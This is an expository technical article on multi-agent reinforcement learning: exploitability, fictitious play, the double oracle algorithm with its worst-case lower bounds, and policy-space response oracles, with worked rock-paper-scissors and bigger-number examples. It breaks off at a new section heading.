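# Growing strategy sets in multi-agent reinforcement learning and exploitation by newly found strategies

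## Games, best responses and exploitability

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error to act in the presence of other decision-makers. Many methods for competitive games build up a collection of strategies by repeatedly training a new strategy to beat some mixture of the existing ones and adding it to the collection. Researchers hope that a strategy is close to unbeatable if nothing in a large collection can beat it, but a result in Go casts doubt on this. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, even though the attacker loses to most amateurs. A few ideas from game theory let us say exactly what such a defeat means.

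### Strategies, values and equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) represents such a game as a table of numbers. The first player picks a row while the second simultaneously picks a column, and the second pays the first the amount in the cell where they meet. A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each row or column, and the player picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the first player uses row i with probability x_i, the second uses column j with probability y_j, and the cell holds a_ij, then the first player's expected payoff is the sum of x_i · a_ij · y_j over all cells. Below, u(σ, π) is this expected payoff when the first player uses σ and the second uses π.

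Go and poker also fit this description, even though they are played over many moves. A pure strategy in these games is a complete rule for what to do in every situation the player can observe. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule a policy, and each policy is one row of the table. Nobody writes the table down because it is exponentially larger than the game tree, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The two sides in a turn-based game are also not equivalent. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) uses the usual remedy, which is to have each pair of strategies play twice with the sides swapped. This makes the game symmetric, so its value, defined below, is 0.

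A best response to an opponent's strategy is a strategy that earns the most possible against it. At least one best response is always a pure strategy, because a mixed strategy earns only the weighted average of what its pure strategies earn. A best response to one opponent can do badly against others. For example, always picking Paper is the best response to a player who always picks Rock, but it loses every game to a player who always picks Scissors.

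A cautious player therefore wants to know what it can secure against an opponent who replies perfectly. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, gives the answer:

max over σ of min over π of u(σ, π) = min over π of max over σ of u(σ, π) = v

The number v is the value of the game. Whatever strategy the other player uses, the first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average, and the second has one that concedes at most v on average. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

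*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives a small example. Each player picks one of two options, and the first player earns 1 if the picks match and 0 if they differ. The first player should mix evenly, and the value is 1/2. Now give the second player a third option that pays the first player 1/4 regardless of the first player's pick. The value drops to 1/4, and any mix that puts probability between 1/4 and 3/4 on the first option is an equilibrium strategy for the first player. So a zero-sum game can have many equilibria but only one value, and giving one player a new option can lower what the other can secure.

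An equilibrium strategy protects against losses but doesn't necessarily exploit weak play. Someone who picks Rock, Paper and Scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always picks Rock.

### Exploitability and NashConv

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that protection:

e(σ) = v − min over π of u(σ, π)

The minimum is the payoff that σ earns against its worst-case opponent. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives this as the traditional definition of exploitability for two-player zero-sum games. The exploitability e(σ) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when σ is an equilibrium strategy. In a symmetric game, e(σ) is the amount the best possible opponent wins from σ.

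NashConv scores a pair of strategies. It takes the amount each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put, and adds the two amounts. In a zero-sum game the players' current payoffs cancel, which leaves

NashConv(σ₁, σ₂) = max over π of u(π, σ₂) − min over π of u(σ₁, π)

Adding and subtracting v shows that this equals the exploitability of σ₁ plus the exploitability of σ₂. The formula is useful in practice because it lets us compute NashConv without knowing v, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability*.

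Definitions of exploitability vary. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, note that researchers often use the word for NashConv in two-player zero-sum games. Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players, as does *RSD-Poker* (2026), while Ganzfried scores a pair of strategies by the larger of the two players' gains. If both players always pick Rock, each could gain 1 by switching to Paper, so the pair's exploitability is 2 under the first definition and 1 under the other two. Readers therefore need to check the definition before comparing published figures. From here on, exploitability means e(σ), the shortfall of a single strategy, and NashConv means the sum of the players' gains.

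Exploitability measures only the worst case. As Timbers and colleagues observe, a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is therefore as exploitable as a program that always resigns, although the first weakness may be far harder to find. Exploitability is also hard to compute exactly, because the minimum is over every possible opponent and finding it requires going through the whole game tree. This is barely feasible for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with roughly 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170.

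### Rock and Paper without Scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of what happens when the list of opponents is incomplete. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose both players know only Rock and Paper. While the full game allows every possible strategy, they are playing a restricted game, in which players may choose only among the strategies found so far. Its payoff matrix leaves out the last row and column of the full one. Paper beats Rock and draws with itself, so both players choosing Paper is the only equilibrium. The value of the restricted game is 0 and Paper's worst payoff in it is 0, so Paper's exploitability there is 0.

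Then somebody finds Scissors. The value of the full game is still 0, but Paper's worst known payoff is now −1, so its exploitability is 1, the highest this game allows. Paper itself has not changed. Its exploitability in the full game was always 1, but before the discovery people could calculate only its exploitability relative to the known strategies, which was 0. When both players of a symmetric game draw on the same set of strategies, the restricted game also has value 0, so a policy's exploitability relative to the known strategies can be lower than its exploitability in the full game but never higher.

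Discovering Scissors also makes Rock useful. Paper did at least as well as Rock against everything in the restricted game, but Rock beats Scissors in the full game. A player who knows that Scissors exists, but can still use only Rock and Paper, does best to play Rock with probability 1/3 and Paper with probability 2/3. That mixture loses an average of 1/3 per game to Paper and the same to Scissors, so its exploitability is 1/3 instead of 1. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) conclude more generally that an agent that appears dominated may always belong to a cycle that has been only partly discovered. Discarding a policy because the current set beats it is therefore risky.

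In rock-paper-scissors, the list of strategies is obviously complete once it has three entries. In Go, nobody can tell whether the list is complete, and each discovery only replaces one restricted game with a larger one. Researchers also have to estimate the payoffs between policies by playing many games. Many researchers call the restricted game with these estimated payoffs an empirical game or meta-game. A meta-strategy is a probability distribution over its policies.

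The missing strategy is so damaging here because the game is non-transitive. Paper beats Rock and Rock beats Scissors, yet Scissors beats Paper. In a transitive game, each player has a rating and the payoff between two players is the difference between their ratings, so a lower-rated player can never beat a higher-rated one. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, so the question for any real game is how large the cyclic part is and where it lies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* argues that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. The defeat of KataGo is a reason not to rely on this, because it completes a cycle at the top level of play: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

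### Learning a response

Reinforcement learning can search for a best response when the table of strategies is too large to write down. The learner plays many games and adjusts its policy, usually a neural network, so that choices that led to higher rewards become more likely. If its opponents are also learning, the best response keeps changing. Lanctot and colleagues point out that against a fixed opponent, or a fixed mixture of opponents, the game reduces to a single-agent decision problem, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can tackle. The optimal policy for that problem is the best response. Training rarely finds it exactly, so the payoff the learner reaches is only a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could get. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for a set of strategies against which no better reply was found with the available computing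 power.

Strong Go programs add tree search to the trained network. KataGo's network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search builds a tree of continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the current board and walks down the tree. When it is the program's turn at a position x, it moves to the next position c with the highest score

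V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions examined from c onward, p(c) is the network's probability for the move, S counts the positions already examined from a given point onward, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good so far. The second favours moves that have a high network probability but that the search has rarely examined. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages for the positions leading to it. The program then tends to play the move it examined most. The number of positions it examines before each move is called the number of visits, and more visits generally mean stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and is much stronger than the best humans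 with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Strictly speaking, the same network with a different number of visits is a different policy, so a win against one setting does not establish a win against another.

KataGo learns by self-play, training against its current self. This method always supplies an opponent of about the right strength, whereas a learner that wins nearly every game gets almost no signal about how to improve. However, Balduzzi and colleagues state that self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. This assumption can fail completely in a non-transitive game. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a learner that begins with Rock finds Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again. It beats its previous self at every step, but its exploitability remains 1.

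In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies instead of the latest one. In each round, both players count how often the other has used each pure strategy and choose the best pure reply to those frequencies. Robinson proved that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs that the players' average strategies guarantee converge to the value of the game. The actions themselves need not converge. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) analyses a rock-paper-scissors sequence in which the players cycle through the three actions forever, in runs that grow by three plays with each cycle. Moon proved that in some games with many equilibria, the averages never settle on a single equilibrium. The game above with the 1/4 option is one of these games.

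Convergence may also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the NashConv of the averages shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. Abernethy and colleagues constructed, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game in which NashConv shrinks only in proportion to t^(−1/k). In one of their games, with 76 actions per player and k = 8, halving NashConv eventually takes about 2^8, or 256, times as many rounds. A convergence proof is therefore little help in judging a policy from a training run of ordinary length.

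Programs that learn large games use a version called fictitious self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes recent implementations as training each new policy against opponents sampled uniformly from all the earlier ones. This differs from self-play only in how it weights the growing list of policies, since self-play puts all the weight on the newest. The double oracle algorithm sets the weights by solving the restricted game, so unlike either of these methods, it accounts for how the policies on the list perform against one another.

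## Double oracle: adding best responses until none helps

The double oracle algorithm grew out of a problem in robot navigation. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) consider a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary tries to watch it. The robot knows where the adversary could put its sensors but cannot detect them, so it has to choose its path in advance, possibly at random. Each step adds a little to the robot's total cost, or much more if a sensor can see it. The robot tries to minimize this total and the adversary tries to maximize it, so the problem is a zero-sum game. The rows of the game matrix are sensor placements, the columns are paths, and each cell holds the cost of that path under that placement.

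If the robot knew the probability of each sensor placement, finding its best path would be easy. It could average the cost of every step over the placements and run Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. If the adversary knew the probability of each path, it could try every placement in turn and keep the best one. These two procedures are the oracles. Finding the equilibrium mixtures directly is much slower, because it means solving a linear program with a constraint for every grid cell and every one of the robot's 16 moves. McMahan and colleagues timed both approaches on a map of a university building:

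| Grid | Sensor placements | Whole linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 s | 15 |

Double oracle was between 12 and 476 times as fast as the linear program in the four cases where both ran. The largest ratios are partly due to the linear program running short of memory, but double oracle was also much faster when memory was not a problem. It works well here because the equilibrium needs few strategies. In one example with 32 possible placements, the adversary's equilibrium strategy puts 99% of its probability on four of them.

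### One round and its two bounds

The algorithm starts with one arbitrary row and one arbitrary column. Each round then has three steps:

1. Solve the restricted game formed by the rows and columns found so far. This gives an equilibrium (p, q), where p is a mixture of known rows and q is a mixture of known columns.
2. Call both oracles. The first player's oracle returns the row r that earns the most against q, out of all the rows in the full game. The second player's oracle returns the column c that concedes the least against p, out of all the columns.
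3. Add r and c to the lists. If both were already there, stop.

The payoffs of the two best responses also say how good the current answer is. Let L = u(p, c) and U = u(r, q). The first player can secure L by playing p, since c is the worst column it could face, so the value of the full game is at least L. The second player can hold the first to U by playing q, so the value is at most U. Hence

L ≤ v ≤ U

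The gap U − L is the NashConv of (p, q), which is the exploitability of p plus that of q. If the robot's average cost is at least 40 against the sensor mixture, whatever path it takes, and at most 42 when it plays the path mixture, wherever the sensors are, then each mixture is within 2 of optimal. McMahan and colleagues therefore suggest stopping once the gap is below a chosen tolerance.

The gap can widen from one round to the next, but the old bounds remain valid because v never changes. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014), in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, therefore keep the highest L and the lowest U found so far. The mixtures that produced those two bounds form a pair whose NashConv equals that U minus that L.

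Some implementations use a weaker test. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) describes a common one, stopping when the value of the restricted game changes by less than a small threshold between rounds. This rule can end the run far too early. In a symmetric game where both players share one strategy list, that value stays at 0, so the rule would end the run at the second round however exploitable the current mixture is.

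### Why the loop ends

Suppose the full game has m rows and n columns. Every round except the last adds at least one new row or column, so there are at most m + n rounds.

In the last round, r and c are both already on the lists. Since p is the best reply to q among the known rows, r cannot earn more against q than p does, so U ≤ u(p, q). The same argument for the columns gives L ≥ u(p, q). Since L ≤ v ≤ U as well, L, v, U and u(p, q) are all equal. The gap is therefore zero, and p and q are equilibrium strategies of the full game as well as the restricted one.

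This proof needs an exact oracle. The row r must do at least as well against q as every other row in the full game, including rows that nobody has examined. If the oracle misses a better row, the payoff it reports is too low to serve as an upper bound, and a gap of zero no longer proves anything. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that if every response is within ε₁ of the best possible and the final restricted equilibrium is accurate to within ε₂, neither player can gain more than ε₁ + ε₂ by switching strategy in the full game. But using this result requires knowing ε₁, and deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee any particular value for it.

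Here is a run on rock-paper-scissors in which both players start with Rock alone:

| Round | Known strategies | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | L and U | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | −1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors | −1 and 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | each with probability 1/3 | no gain | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Exploitability doesn't improve in the second round, even though the list has grown. The best mixture of Rock and Paper would have lowered it to 1/3, but the restricted equilibrium is computed without Scissors. An oracle whose search excluded Scissors would find no reply that beats Paper, and the algorithm would stop with an apparent gap of zero.

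### The bigger-number game

The limit of m + n rounds is too high to be useful in a game with a huge number of strategies. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, constructed games in which double oracle does take that long. In the simplest, each player secretly picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. Equal numbers score nothing. Otherwise the player with the larger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. The highest number beats every other number, so the only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

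Suppose both players start with 0. The number 1 wins 2 points against it and every larger number wins only 1, so both oracles return 1. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both players pick 1, and the best response is 2. In general, when the restricted game contains the numbers 0 to t, both players pick t and the oracles return t + 1. The exploitability stays at 2, the most this game allows, until the players find n − 1, and then it drops to 0.

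This also shows why beating most opponents is a poor sign of low exploitability. Halfway through the run, the current strategy is as exploitable as always picking 0, even though it beats about half of all the strategies in the game and every other strategy on the list.

Choosing a different mixture of the known numbers would not speed up double oracle. Let t be the largest number the opponent plays with positive probability. Then t + 1 wins 2 points against t and at least 1 point against every other number in the mixture, while any larger number wins exactly 1 point against each of them. The best response is therefore never larger than t + 1. Fictitious play and self-play would also climb one number at a time if they started from 0 and used exact best responses. A less accurate oracle could do better here, because it might return the highest number immediately, even though that number wins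 only 1 point.

A game with a billion strategies might seem bound to be slow, but the rules of this one are very short. Let n = 2^k, and have the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time from the left, without seeing each other's digits. To work out the score, the game only has to keep track of the difference between the two numbers written so far. If that difference is d and the next digits are b₁ and b₂, the new difference is

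2d + b₁ − b₂

A lead of 1 stays at 1 only if the leader writes 0 and the other player writes 1, as in 1000 and 0111, which are 8 and 7. Any other pair of digits increases the lead to at least 2, and it can never return to 1. The game therefore needs only five states at each digit: level, either player ahead by one, and either player ahead by more. With 30 digits, the game has roughly 150 states but more than a billion pure strategies, and double oracle starting from 0 adds nearly all of those strategies.

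A player who happens to start with n − 1 avoids this, because there is nothing left to find. Zhang and Sandholm therefore draw both starting numbers at random. The larger is on average about two-thirds of the way up, so double oracle still has to go through about a third of the 2^k numbers.

### Ties and starting policies

Double oracle leaves some choices open. A restricted game may have several equilibria, and several strategies may be equally good responses. In the bigger-number game, every restricted equilibrium and every best response is unique, so the slow run doesn't depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. The other zero-sum examples make different assumptions:

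| Game | Starting policies | Choice of restricted equilibrium | Choice of best response | Gain that persists for exponentially many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | any | any | any | about 1/2^k |
| Bigger number | random | unique | unique | constant |
| Bigger number without the bonus | random | unique | worst case | constant |
| Tree of one-move games | worst case | worst case | worst case | about 1/k |

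In the string game, one player picks k binary digits and the other tries to guess them all. An exact equilibrium needs all 2^k strings, so double oracle is slow to reach one whatever order it adds them in. However, it finds a good approximation quickly: after 2t rounds, neither player can gain more than about 1/t by switching strategies.

Without the 2-point bonus, every larger number in the bigger-number game is an equally good response. Double oracle then takes exponentially long only if the oracle keeps returning the smallest winning number. If the oracle returned the largest, double oracle would finish in one round.

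In the tree game, chance picks one of k small games, the players see which one it is, and each makes one move. The run is slow because the second player keeps adding responses that only tie with those it already has. Zhang and Sandholm point out that adding a response only when it gains more than some fixed amount would rule out this example. That rule would not help with the other three games. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether double oracle can take exponentially long on a game tree without worst-case choices.

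Fast best responses are not enough to make every large game easy, and this limit applies to far more algorithms than double oracle. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) study efficient players that repeatedly play a game with N strategies each and can call best-response oracles. For any such players, there is a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which their average payoff is probably still at least 1/4 away from equilibrium after about √N steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 2^k strategies, that is about 2^(k/2) steps.

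In some games, though, a better choice of mixture would help a great deal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study rules that choose the mixture using only the payoffs in the restricted game. For each such rule, they construct a symmetric game with N strategies in which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first, even with exact oracles. They can also construct the game so that a different rule solves it in at most S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of strategies in an equilibrium. However, this faster rule needs payoffs from outside the restricted game, which are usually unavailable in a large game.

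### Adding moves instead of whole strategies

Double oracle is usually much faster than these examples suggest. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are typically enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate. The method tends to need few rounds when some equilibrium uses only a few strategies, as in the robot problem. But a small equilibrium doesn't guarantee few rounds, since the bigger-number game has an equilibrium with just one strategy. Bošanský and colleagues describe predicting the number of rounds as an open problem.

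Progress is slow partly because each strategy has to specify a move for every situation. McAleer and colleagues give the example of a game in which the first player chooses one of two rock-paper-scissors tables for both to play at. The second player needs a move for each table, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 pure strategies. With ten tables there would be 3^10, or 59,049. Double oracle treats "Rock at the first table, Paper at the second" and "Rock at the first table, Scissors at the second" as unrelated strategies, although they differ in only one move. In the two-table game, double oracle added all nine strategies in 122 of 150 runs with exact oracles and random starting strategies.

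Bošanský and colleagues avoid this by adding sequences of moves. Their restricted game is a smaller game tree containing only the positions that the allowed sequences can reach. One player may have a sequence leading to a position where the other has no allowed reply, so the algorithm gives each player a default move for such positions. It then values the position as if the player to move follows the defaults from there on while the opponent replies perfectly. An arbitrary value could break the bounds on v or stop the algorithm from adding a necessary sequence. With this rule, the algorithm always reaches an exact equilibrium in a number of rounds at most polynomial in the size of the game tree. It was much faster than solving the full linear program on a border-patrol game and on a version of noughts and crosses with hidden moves. On simplified poker it was not always faster, but it used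 less memory and could solve larger versions.

Extensive-form double oracle, or XDO, lets a player combine moves from different known strategies. In each situation a player can recognise, the restricted game allows every move that at least one known strategy uses there. If the player knows "Rock, then Paper" and "Paper, then Scissors", it can also play Rock at the first table and Scissors at the second. A best response can improve on the restricted equilibrium only by using a move that isn't yet allowed somewhere. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of situations the players can face, rather than the number of complete strategies. On Leduc poker, a small poker game that researchers often use as a test, McAleer and colleagues found that XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than ordinary double oracle after 150.

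These limits depend on the size of the full game tree, which can be far larger than a short description of the game. The bigger-number game needs only about 5k states, but its tree has 4^k endings because the two players can write four pairs of digits at each of k steps. A limit polynomial in the size of this tree is therefore exponential in k.

Counting rounds can also be misleading, because a single round may take a lot of computation. XDO solves its restricted games with an iterative method whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T iterations, so halving the error takes about four times as many iterations. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, note that XDO halves the permitted error with every new restricted game, so after ten halvings the solver may need about a million times as many iterations as at the start. They prove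 that the total computation can grow exponentially with the number of situations the players face, even though the number of rounds does not. Their alternative, periodic double oracle, calls the oracles at regular intervals without waiting for the solver to reach a set accuracy, and its total computation grows only polynomially.

Other methods treat the run as one continuous learning process. Online double oracle gradually shifts probability towards strategies that have done well and adds best responses along the way. Its exploitability is at most proportional to √(m ln m / T), where T is the number of learning steps and m is the number of strategies on the longer of the two final lists. The formula doesn't include the size of the full game, but m can grow to that size, as it does in the bigger-number game.

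Online double oracle resets all its probabilities to equal whenever a strategy joins the list, which throws away what it has learned. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start, which can be calculated from its payoff against the opponent's average play so far. If adding strategies doesn't disturb the existing weights too much, the bound on exploitation improves to √(m/T). This bound covers only strategies on the final lists, so a strategy the run never found could still do much better.

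### Games with a small hidden set of good strategies

Some enormous games may contain only a few strategies worth considering. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, have debates between AI systems in mind, where a strategy could be an entire argument. Nearly every possible string of words is nonsense, and only a tiny fraction are grammatical and relevant. They assume that a player has N strategies, of which an unknown set R of r strategies is better than the rest, and write the player's payoffs as

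A = A₀ + ρA₁

The entries of A₀ are 1 for strategies in R and 0 for all others. The entries of A₁ can be anything between 0 and 1, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. A strategy in R therefore earns at least 1 and a strategy outside R earns at most ρ, whatever the opponent does.

Every best response must then belong to R. The algorithm of Buzaglo and colleagues, which they describe as a variant of double oracle, starts with an arbitrary strategy and adds best responses to the opponent's past play. Because it adds only members of R, its list stays short even if N is very large. They measure its performance by swap regret, which is how much more a player could have earned by consistently replacing each strategy it used with some other one. After T rounds, the swap regret is at most proportional to √(T r³ log r), regardless of N. If every player's average swap regret falls to zero, their play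 approaches a correlated equilibrium, a looser form of Nash equilibrium in which the players' choices may depend on one another.

The full algorithm also performs nearly as well as the best single strategy in hindsight when no hidden set exists. To do this quickly in a very large game, it needs an oracle that can find best responses to payoffs with random noise added. Hazan and Koren's lower bound shows that an ordinary best-response oracle is not enough.

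Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be too restrictive for some games. It requires R to include any strategy that earns more than a member of R against even one opponent. In the bigger-number game, t + 1 earns more against t than the highest number does, so R has to contain every number except possibly 0. In Go, if KataGo is in R, so is the attacker that beats it, because the attacker does better against KataGo than another copy of KataGo would. But most amateurs do better than the attacker against an amateur, so R also has to include ordinary amateur play and is no longer small.

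## Policy-space response oracles: learning the best response

Double oracle needs a procedure that returns an exact best response from the full game. Shortest-path search did this for the robot, but no practical procedure does it for Go. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which use reinforcement learning instead. Each strategy in the restricted game is a neural network, and each round adds networks trained to do well against the current mixture of opponents.

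The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues lists three differences between policy-space response oracles and double oracle. The responses may be approximate, the mixture they are trained against need not be an equilibrium, and the payoffs are estimated from simulated games.

### The training loop

PSRO starts with a single policy per player, which moves at random. Each round then has four steps:

1. Before every training game, draw one policy for each opponent from that opponent's meta-strategy. These policies stay fixed.
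2. Train a new network for each player over many such games.
3. Add the new networks to the lists and play them against the existing ones to fill in the missing entries of the payoff table.
4. Compute a new meta-strategy for each player from the larger table.

The learner is not told which opponent it is facing. At the start of a poker game it has to do well against the whole mixture, but the opponent's bets gradually reveal its policy, so a network with memory can adapt during the game.

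A run produces a mixture of networks, which a player can use by drawing one network at the start of each game. To compute the mixture's exploitability in a small game, Lanctot and colleagues convert it into a single policy. In each situation, they average the networks' move probabilities, weighting each network by its probability in the meta-strategy times the probability that it would make its own earlier moves leading to that situation. If two networks are equally likely in the meta-strategy but would make those moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets nine times the weight of the second.

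### Choosing the mixture

The procedure that turns the payoff table into a mixture is the meta-strategy solver. Changing it turns the same loop into several older methods. Suppose the opponent has K finished policies and one more in training, listed last:

| Probabilities | Method |
|---|---|
| (0, …, 0, 0, 1) | Independent learning, where each player trains against the other's current learner |
| (0, …, 0, 1, 0) | Iterated best response, where each player trains against the newest finished policy |
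| (1/K, …, 1/K, 0) | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the restricted game, then 0 | Double oracle |

If both sides of a symmetric game share one network, independent learning becomes self-play.

Lanctot and colleagues saw problems with both fictitious play and double oracle. Fictitious play ignores the payoffs between policies, so it can give a strong policy more weight only by finding the same response again. Double oracle often gives known policies a probability of zero, so the new network gets no practice against those policies and may play badly in situations that only they create. As a compromise, Lanctot and colleagues give every policy a probability of at least γ/(K+1), where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of exploration.

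One solver that does this is projected replicator dynamics. It borrows an equation from evolutionary biology in which successful types become more common:

dx_k/dt = x_k · [(Ay)_k − x·Ay]

Here x is the player's mixture, y is the opponent's and A is the payoff table. The term (Ay)_k is what policy k earns against y, and x·Ay is what the whole mixture earns. A policy that earns more than the mixture gains probability, and one that earns less loses it. Without a floor, a policy whose probability reached zero could never return, because the change in x_k is proportional to x_k itself. If any probability is below the floor after a small step, the solver therefore moves to the nearest mixture that respects the floor.

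In the game with only Rock and Paper, the plain equation pushes the probability of Paper towards 1. With γ = 0.4 and two policies, neither probability can fall below 0.2, so the mixture settles at Rock 0.2 and Paper 0.8. Scissors is still the best response, but its average payoff per game falls from 1 to 0.6.

The floor can also do harm. In the bigger-number game, a player who has found every number should always pick the highest. With γ = 0.4, it would keep picking lower numbers almost 40% of the time. The floor would not shorten the search either, because no mixture does in that game.

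Training and final play can use different mixtures. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) searched for rules to compute both. They used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. They then simplified the winning program by hand into a rule called PM-PSRO, which uses one mixture for both. PM-PSRO scores each policy by how far its payoff exceeds the plain average over all policies on the list. It adds up these scores over many steps, sets probabilities in proportion to the positive totals, and averages the resulting mixtures.

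After 100 rounds on 18 small games, PM-PSRO was among the three least exploitable methods in every game and the least exploitable in 12. The alternatives included uniform mixtures, equilibria and projected replicator dynamics. Li and colleagues used exact best responses and exact payoffs throughout, which isolates the effect of the mixture. They did not test whether the advantage holds with a learned oracle.

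### Playing with strangers

Two agents that learn side by side can become good at playing each other and bad at playing anyone else. Lanctot and colleagues call this joint-policy correlation and measured it in small first-person grid worlds. They repeated each training run several times, changing only the random seed. Then they paired player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run and recorded the two players' combined reward over 100 games. If D is the average for pairs from the same run and O the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

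(D − O) / D

In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. In gathering, the agents collect apples, and in pathfind both earn a point when both have reached their destinations. The table compares independent learning with deep cognitive hierarchies, or DCH, a parallel version of PSRO:

| Game | Independent, same run | Independent, different runs | Loss | DCH, same run | DCH, different runs | Loss |
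|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

Computing the losses for small3 from the published averages gives 60.7% and 13.1%, which don't match the published losses. The improvement is large either way. But in every game except small3, DCH pairs from the same run scored less than independent pairs.

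DCH fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once, arranged in levels. Each process trains one policy against a mixture of policies from lower levels and regularly reloads the latest saved copies. These runs used ten levels, but on small4 three levels were enough to cut the loss to 24.6%, and five cut it to 15.6%. Playing only the top-level policy instead of the mixture increased the loss to 14.7% on small2 and 27% on small3, but reduced it to 11.8% on small4.

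The unfamiliar partners in this test came from other runs of the same algorithm and weren't trained to exploit the agents they met. A small loss therefore shows that an agent copes with such partners, but an opponent looking for its weaknesses could still do much better against it.

### Exploitability in Leduc poker

Leduc poker has only six cards and two betting rounds, so Lanctot and colleagues could compute NashConv exactly. They compared PSRO and DCH with neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network to reproduce the average of its past play. PSRO and DCH reduced NashConv faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with a lower NashConv. Lanctot and colleagues suspect that it learned more accurate probabilities for decisions late in a hand, while PSRO and DCH can only mix complete policies. For comparison, counterfactual regret minimisation, which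 goes through the whole game tree in every iteration, reached a NashConv of 0.064 after 500 iterations.

PSRO and DCH were more exploitable than neural fictitious self-play, but they won more against fixed opponents, which were a random player and strategies from counterfactual regret minimisation. Of the exploration values tested in DCH, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest NashConv, while γ = 0.1 gave the highest winnings against fixed players. Testing against a few known opponents can therefore favour the more exploitable policy.

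### When training finds no improvement

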